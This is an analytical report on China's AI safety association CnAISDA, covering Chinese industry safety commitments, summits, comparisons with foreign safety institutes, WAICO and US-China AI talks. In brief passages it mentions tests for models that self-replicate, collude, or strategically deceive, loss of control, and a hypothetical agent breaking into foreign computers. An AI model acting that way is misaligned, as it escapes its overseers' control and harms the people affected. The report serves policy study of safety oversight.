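The session's most definite product was a revised set of voluntary promises by Chinese companies. The AI Industry Alliance, which is part of CAICT, had published the first version in December 2024 with 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. The 2025 version has seven commitments:

1. Set up a team responsible for safety.
2. Test models for safety.
3. Protect data.
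4. Secure the computing infrastructure.
5. Be open about how models work.
6. Prevent risks in "frontier fields" and assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings.
7. Take part in international discussions and share good practice.

The first five promises did not change. The sixth had been to advance research on frontier safety, and it had mentioned AI agents and embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines. The new wording covers more than research but drops both examples and leaves "frontier" risks undefined, so it would be hard to prove that a company had broken the promise.

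AI Frontiers says that the 2024 commitments closely mirror those that developers from around the world made at the Seoul summit. But the Seoul signatories also promised to define in advance what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. None of the seven Chinese commitments covers when a company should stop developing or deploying a model.

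Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek signed the second round. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek and some other important companies were conspicuously absent. AI Safety in China describes five new companies as joining the original 17, which would still include DeepSeek. Most likely, DeepSeek did not sign the new text and CAICT's website kept the earlier names. In that case, DeepSeek's 2024 promises would still stand, but it has not made the new one about international cooperation. It is unclear whether DeepSeek refused. The five newcomers are Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, which mostly sell phones, network equipment and cybersecurity. DeepSeek's signature would have meant more than all of theirs, because DeepSeek builds some of China's most capable models.

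The evidence on compliance is thin and mostly discouraging. CAICT's website summarises 43 ways of carrying out the commitments, but AI Safety in China found them generic, with little detail on what individual companies do. AI Frontiers wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. How far companies have kept the Shanghai version since then is unclear.

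Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of essays for the Asia Society, found that China's leading developers generally treated safety as a matter of obeying rules, not as a research priority, and considered the existing rules burdensome. Several people told Graylin that American chip controls made this worse by leaving developers with less computing power for tests. Testing advanced models does use a lot of computing power, though the argument is also convenient for the developers.

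The association lent its name to the commitments and gave them a public platform, while CAICT and the industry alliance did the work. According to China Daily, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, mentioned voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies and credited the alliance with coordinating them.

### India and the second Shanghai conference

CnAISDA launched at a global AI summit, so the next summit, in India in February 2026, was an obvious place for it to reappear. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke for China. Two researchers from I-AIIG, Xue's institute at Tsinghua, also took part. Liang Zheng was the Chinese expert in a working group and commented on the summit's final documents. Wang Jingyu travelled with the delegation and attended an official side event on the science of frontier AI safety.

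In its report on the summit, I-AIIG (2026) credited this work to the institute and did not mention the association. The association may still have had some part in it, but Tsinghua's researchers evidently did not need its name to join the delegation or attend a meeting on the association's subject.

Xi Jinping opened the Shanghai conference with a speech on 17 July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it his first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. She doubts that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by losing control, since "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control or cybersecurity. The speech was still helpful to the association, whose founders had warned about the danger for years.

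The association held its workshop on testing, standards and cooperation the next evening. Staff from the Institute for AI International Governance counted more than 70 participants. Yao divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means that people think less well as they rely on machines. He also described Tsinghua's work on safety tests and on automating them. Other speakers covered ways to measure countries' AI capabilities, safety benchmarks, and a "maturity model", which grades how well developed an organisation's safety practices are.

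Participants discussed how countries could recognise one another's standards and what AI safety institutions should do. The discussion was more technical than the 2025 plenary and probably more useful to people who run tests. The organisers promised closer exchanges with safety institutions abroad but did not report a joint test, a shared standard or an agreement.

### Foreign institutes and the International Network

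The workshop is the best evidence of the association's contact with foreign governments. Members of conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India attended, along with science officials from embassies. The organisers did not identify these attendees, so it is unclear whether any worked for a safety institute. There is no known agreement or joint test between the association and a foreign institute.

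Much of the contact between China and these countries takes place outside the association. Britain and China held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, and BAAI worked with Singapore under its own name. The most practical link is Inspect, a program from the British institute. AI Frontiers reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory used it to run its tests for extreme risks. Inspect is free for anyone to use, so the laboratory did not need a partnership.

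In December 2025, the network of institutes that had met in San Francisco without China renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. It still had its original ten members, including Britain, the United States, Kenya and Singapore. The members have given no clear public position on whether China could join.

In February 2025 DigiChina thought that China was positioning the association "to take a seat at the table", but it does not have one. The new name of the group it would join might make it slightly easier to invite the association, since a group that compares methods of measurement can invite a laboratory with good methods without judging the government behind it, though Washington would still have to tolerate the invitation.

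The renaming, which followed similar changes in Britain and the United States, has also made the association's English name look dated.

### Form, money and staff

The British and American bodies began as new units inside government, while CnAISDA, like the Canadian and French institutes, draws on organisations that already existed. Most staffing and funding figures date from the launches, so they are a guide to scale, not current spending.

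| | Legal form | Money and staff | Testing of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Network of eight institutions; the responsible ministry is unclear | No budget or staff of its own as of October 2025 | Members test in their own names |
| Britain | Part of the science and technology ministry | £100 million for the taskforce it grew out of; just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than 100 staff later | Tests developers' models, some before release |
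| United States | Part of the Commerce Department's standards agency | Federal staff and budget | Tests models by agreement with developers |
| Canada | Federal institute that works through existing research bodies | C$50 million over five years at launch | Mainly supports research |
| France | Group of existing state bodies with no separate legal identity | Mostly the member bodies' own staff | Member bodies contribute their expertise |

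Like France's safety institute, CnAISDA is a network, so its structure doesn't disqualify it from the title. The more important difference is that the French government has said which of its offices direct the institute's work, and a foreign partner can take a complaint or request to them. CnAISDA has no known equivalent, and it is unclear whether it can ask a member to share a test.

Money matters more in the comparison with Canada. A modest budget lets an institute pay researchers to study a neglected problem, while CnAISDA has to rely on one of its members already studying it.

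The American body has the clearest advantage on standards because it is part of the agency that develops them. Some CnAISDA members contribute to Chinese standards, but TC260, the committee that writes the main ones, is not part of the association.

### Do the members' tests count?

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant who spoke on a panel at the 2026 conference, thinks foreigners have been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. In his part of the essays by Graylin and colleagues, he argues that Beijing is spreading the work among laboratories, governance institutes, standards bodies and developers. It governs semiconductors and quantum technology in much the same way. On this view, the British institute should be compared with all of the Chinese testers together.

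His best example is the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It trains large models of its own, so its engineers know from experience how a model changes during training and where tests go wrong. Its OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of benchmarks. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing extreme risks, along with tests of 18 models. The tests covered:

- cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks;
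- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI systems that do AI research without control, copy themselves or collude;
- strategic deception, in which a model hides what it is doing.

The framework, which comes from a CnAISDA member, sets early warning indicators and red lines for these risks. CnAISDA's launch document had called for early warning thresholds five months earlier without defining any. There is no sign that the association has asked its other members to adopt the framework's indicators and red lines.

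AI Frontiers considered the framework and tests a significant step, and cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who saw the laboratory's work as converging with American and British evaluations. But AI Frontiers judged that testing in China was still much less developed than in the United States and Britain.

Triolo also sees weaknesses in the laboratory, which develops models, receives government support, does business and might also judge its competitors. He found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect regulators' decisions.

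The British institute also started without legal power to demand access. The main difference is that its testers don't build rival models, whereas a Chinese developer would be showing an unreleased system to a competitor, which it has an obvious reason to avoid. The laboratory can download and examine open models without permission, but only after release.

Observers also disagree about what Chinese officials want tested. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" still meant mainly security and control of information, that weapons got little attention, and that developers paid almost none to loss of control. Triolo, writing about the same conference, thought this was beginning to change. Both may be right, since Graylin was describing regulators and companies, and Triolo mainly the safety institutions.

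Triolo's argument is stronger as a claim about China than as a claim about CnAISDA. The network he describes includes Zeng's Beijing-AISI, TC260 and the leading developers, none of which belongs to the association. Concordia AI, which helped write the Shanghai framework, is not a member either. If CnAISDA closed, its members would presumably keep testing as before, whereas closing the British institute would end most of the British government's own tests.

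### Is it mainly diplomacy?

The association's stated purpose is to represent China in dialogue with safety institutes, and its two main events since Paris were conference sessions with foreign guests. AI Frontiers calls it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system" and says it cannot yet do significant independent research, testing or policy work.

It is harder to call the association a front, in the sense of a body that hides its real purpose, because Fu Ying and Xue said at the launch that it was a network for dialogue. But for a diplomatic body, it handles little diplomacy. Tsinghua's researchers went to India under another name, and the British and Chinese governments talk directly. "Contact point" describes the association better than "front" or "safety institute".

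The association could do more without a large staff. If several members ran the same tests on the same models and published the results under the association's name, foreign institutes could compare them with their own. Graylin found that several people he met spontaneously supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. Participants at the association's July workshop discussed a similar idea. Independence would still be a difficulty, because most of the association's members depend on the state or on companies. Tanner and colleagues report that specialists who discussed the 2026 summits generally agreed on the need for independent evaluators beyond the safety institutes.

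### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has put more effort into a different international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the July 2025 conference, and a short official notice gave Shanghai as its tentative home. Xi and a vice foreign minister repeated the proposal later that year but added few details, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement.

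Caixin Global (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body outside the UN system, although António Guterres attended the signing. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia, but no major Western democracy. Its main purpose is to help developing countries build and use AI. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from those countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

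WAICO can be read as China's attempt to build a rival to the UN's new bodies and set standards before they do. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina, calls it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led groups, though she notes that China's earlier organisations of this kind have not been very successful. It can also be read as doing the same useful work as the UN, which the two could combine. Graylin thinks the first reading is right about China's intentions and the second about what WAICO will do. His view is persuasive, because training officials in poorer countries is useful whatever the sponsor hopes to gain.

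CnAISDA has no known role in WAICO and could not easily join, since WAICO's members are governments. It could advise WAICO or supply testers, and one of its proposals at launch was to help other countries with platforms for safety testing. Such a project could draw on WAICO's member governments and the technical skill of CnAISDA's members. But WAICO's programme has so far focused much more on access to AI than on extreme risk, so it may not want the work on extreme risk that CnAISDA's founders most want to offer.

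### The US-China dialogue

Washington and Beijing agreed to hold government talks on AI when President Donald Trump visited China in May 2026. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes this as the end of a two-year freeze. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups.

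China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the first exchange took place in September, during trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and to meet again by November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives 27 November as the date of that meeting, but its result is unclear. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

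Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. As he describes it, the agreement extends the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. The Chinese version, which Rediff quotes from Xinhua, is more general and refers to keeping AI "under human control".

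The association has no known part in any of this. Economic officials lead the talks on both sides, whereas the association is a network of professors. Yet one stated aim of the talks is to share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, and CnAISDA's members are among the few Chinese institutions with much experience of such testing.

People close to the association have offered ideas for the talks. Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which helped host the 2026 workshop. Just before the May summit, she proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises, and a way for the two governments to warn each other of incidents. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and preferred narrow subjects on which both sides face the same risk. The September agreement on an incident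 channel resembles her proposal for incident warnings, but specialists in both countries had suggested similar things, so the resemblance is weak evidence that anyone at Tsinghua influenced the agreement.

The incident channel may be the association's best opportunity. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo said the channel would probably need technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions or new regulators. First, he said, each government would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. An AI agent that broke into computers in the other country would be a likely case.

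CnAISDA could not do the first part, because it has no power over companies. The Cyberspace Administration, which already regulates them, would be a more natural place for the channel. The association's members could usefully help judge whether a reported incident was an accident, an attack or a false alarm. But that work would bring them into contact with American technical staff, and the export rules on BAAI would limit what the Americans could share with it.
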